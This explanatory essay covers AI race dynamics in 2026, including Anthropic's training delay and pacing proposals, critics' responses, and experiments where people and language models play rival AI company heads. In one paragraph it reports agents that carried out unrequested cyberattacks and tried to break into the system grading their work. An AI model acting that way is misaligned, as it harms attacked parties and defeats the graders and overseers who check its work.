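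Giving every company a veto would create the opposite problem. If a release would make the world better off by 1, at least one of the five would wrongly block it 58 percent of the time.

Real AI companies' estimates of the risk are not independent. Their researchers read the same papers and move between companies, so they probably share many errors. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make the average estimate less reliable, because averaging does not remove a mistake that everyone has made. Companies also differ in what they stand to gain, so the first to release may be the one with the most to gain rather than the one most optimistic about the risk. Tan uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for the saviour premium, but the curse can arise without rivalry or a belief that one is safer than others.

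People who consider the work too dangerous can refuse to join an AI company or can leave it. This may make the remaining staff more optimistic on average without any of them changing their mind.

### Slowing down in 2026

Fear of their own technology has had some effect on what the companies do. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

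Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to break into the system that graded their work. He wrote that every leading AI company should act as if this had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

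He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for other companies. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support for limiting the pace of progress.

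On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

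Anthropic also moved technical staff to alignment, security and related work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens had already switched and more than 100 others were following.

Amodei called the six-week training delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would equal half its lead. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this estimate was slightly too low. The estimated postponement is short because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

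The 14-day wait may matter more. The same group estimated that applying it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would lose little in the meantime, because they could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and none of these measures comes close to that. The two sets of estimates both rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so they do not confirm each other.

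Counting days also leaves out the safety work Anthropic does with the extra time. If 100 more people working on safety make a future model easier to control, the risk could fall by more than it would from a few days' delay alone. Nobody has estimated the size of that benefit.

Anthropic's measures are partly self-deterrence. The alignment work is meant to prevent blowback, in which the company's own system acts against its makers. But Amodei also wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from thieves. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is weaker evidence of self-deterrence than a halt after failed tests would be.

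The delay does not seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors, since its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. But the rise is hard to interpret, because rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic's AI had found ways to defeat encryption.

Amodei also wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This limit is much looser than the one Arthur Compton supposedly set for the atomic bomb, which was a specific probability. Someone could think that safe AI is possible but unlikely and still meet Amodei's condition for continuing.

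### Critics inside and outside the companies

Researchers have left AI companies over safety before. In May 2024, Tan recounts, both leaders of the OpenAI team meant to keep superintelligence under control resigned, and the company then disbanded the team. In 2026 several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic. One of them, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. More than 100 protesters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

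The November measures did not satisfy these critics. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

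Lifland welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is too short to allow this without an agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

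Amodei argued that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build AI first and because the technology has great benefits. He instead proposed regulation under which companies would have to assess the risks of each new model and admit outside testers, and would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

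Lifland and Amodei agree that falling behind China would be dangerous, but they disagree about how China would respond to a pause. Amodei expects China to keep going. Lifland thinks that stopping first would show Beijing that the United States was serious, so China's restraint depends partly on America's. In terms of the saviour premium, he thinks a pause would lower k.

Dave Karpf asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its head proposed slowing down. A leader may gain from rules that keep everyone in place, and other critics have warned that government intervention could protect the established companies. This suspicion is reasonable for the proposed laws, but it does not explain the training delay well, because Anthropic imposed the delay on itself and it gives rivals time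 to catch up.

### Putting people in charge of an AI company

Experiments can vary the danger while holding everything else constant, which never happens with real companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired about 340 people to play the heads of rival AI companies.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more immediately, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it.

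A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. Its probability was the share of their choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The risk depended only on the winner's own choices and a setback harmed nobody else, so the experiment is close to a pure test of blowback.

The rules imply very different advice at the three levels. The table shows the average earnings of someone who makes the same choice in every round, calculated from the game's payoffs.

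| Maximum risk | Rival always safe: play safe | Rival always safe: play unsafe | Rival always unsafe: play safe | Rival always unsafe: play unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 percent, unsafe development is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the game becomes a trust game. A player choosing between these two strategies at 60 percent should play safe only if they think the rival is at least 68 percent likely to do so, but at 90 percent a 3 percent chance is enough.

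Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the groups at 60 and 90 percent, and they found no significant difference in how often players chose unsafe development. Both groups were somewhat more cautious than the group at 10 percent, but after the first round that difference was not statistically significant either. A test of each player's general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices.

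The other player's behavior mattered more. In one of the main analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one. Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation, but it is consistent with the idea that restraint depends on what people expect of their rivals. The experiment also suggests that a higher risk of ruin may not restrain people as much as the formulas predict, at least in a laboratory game.

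In August 2026 a team that included both researchers repeated the game with AI language models as players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds.

| Players | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
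| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Higher risk had no consistent effect on the models, whose responses to it varied widely. Pham and colleagues also used a theoretical model, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population, to predict how often players would choose unsafe development. It predicted 99 percent at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. The human players had not shown such a sharp drop between 60 and 90 percent risk.

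The language models probably were not weighing the risk at all. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 percent of the time. When they described the same game through different stories, the model made unsafe choices between zero and about a third of the time.

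The prompt's description of the company's executive also had a large effect. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it chose unsafe development 6 percent of the time if the prompt described a cautious executive and 63 percent of the time if the prompt described a bold one.
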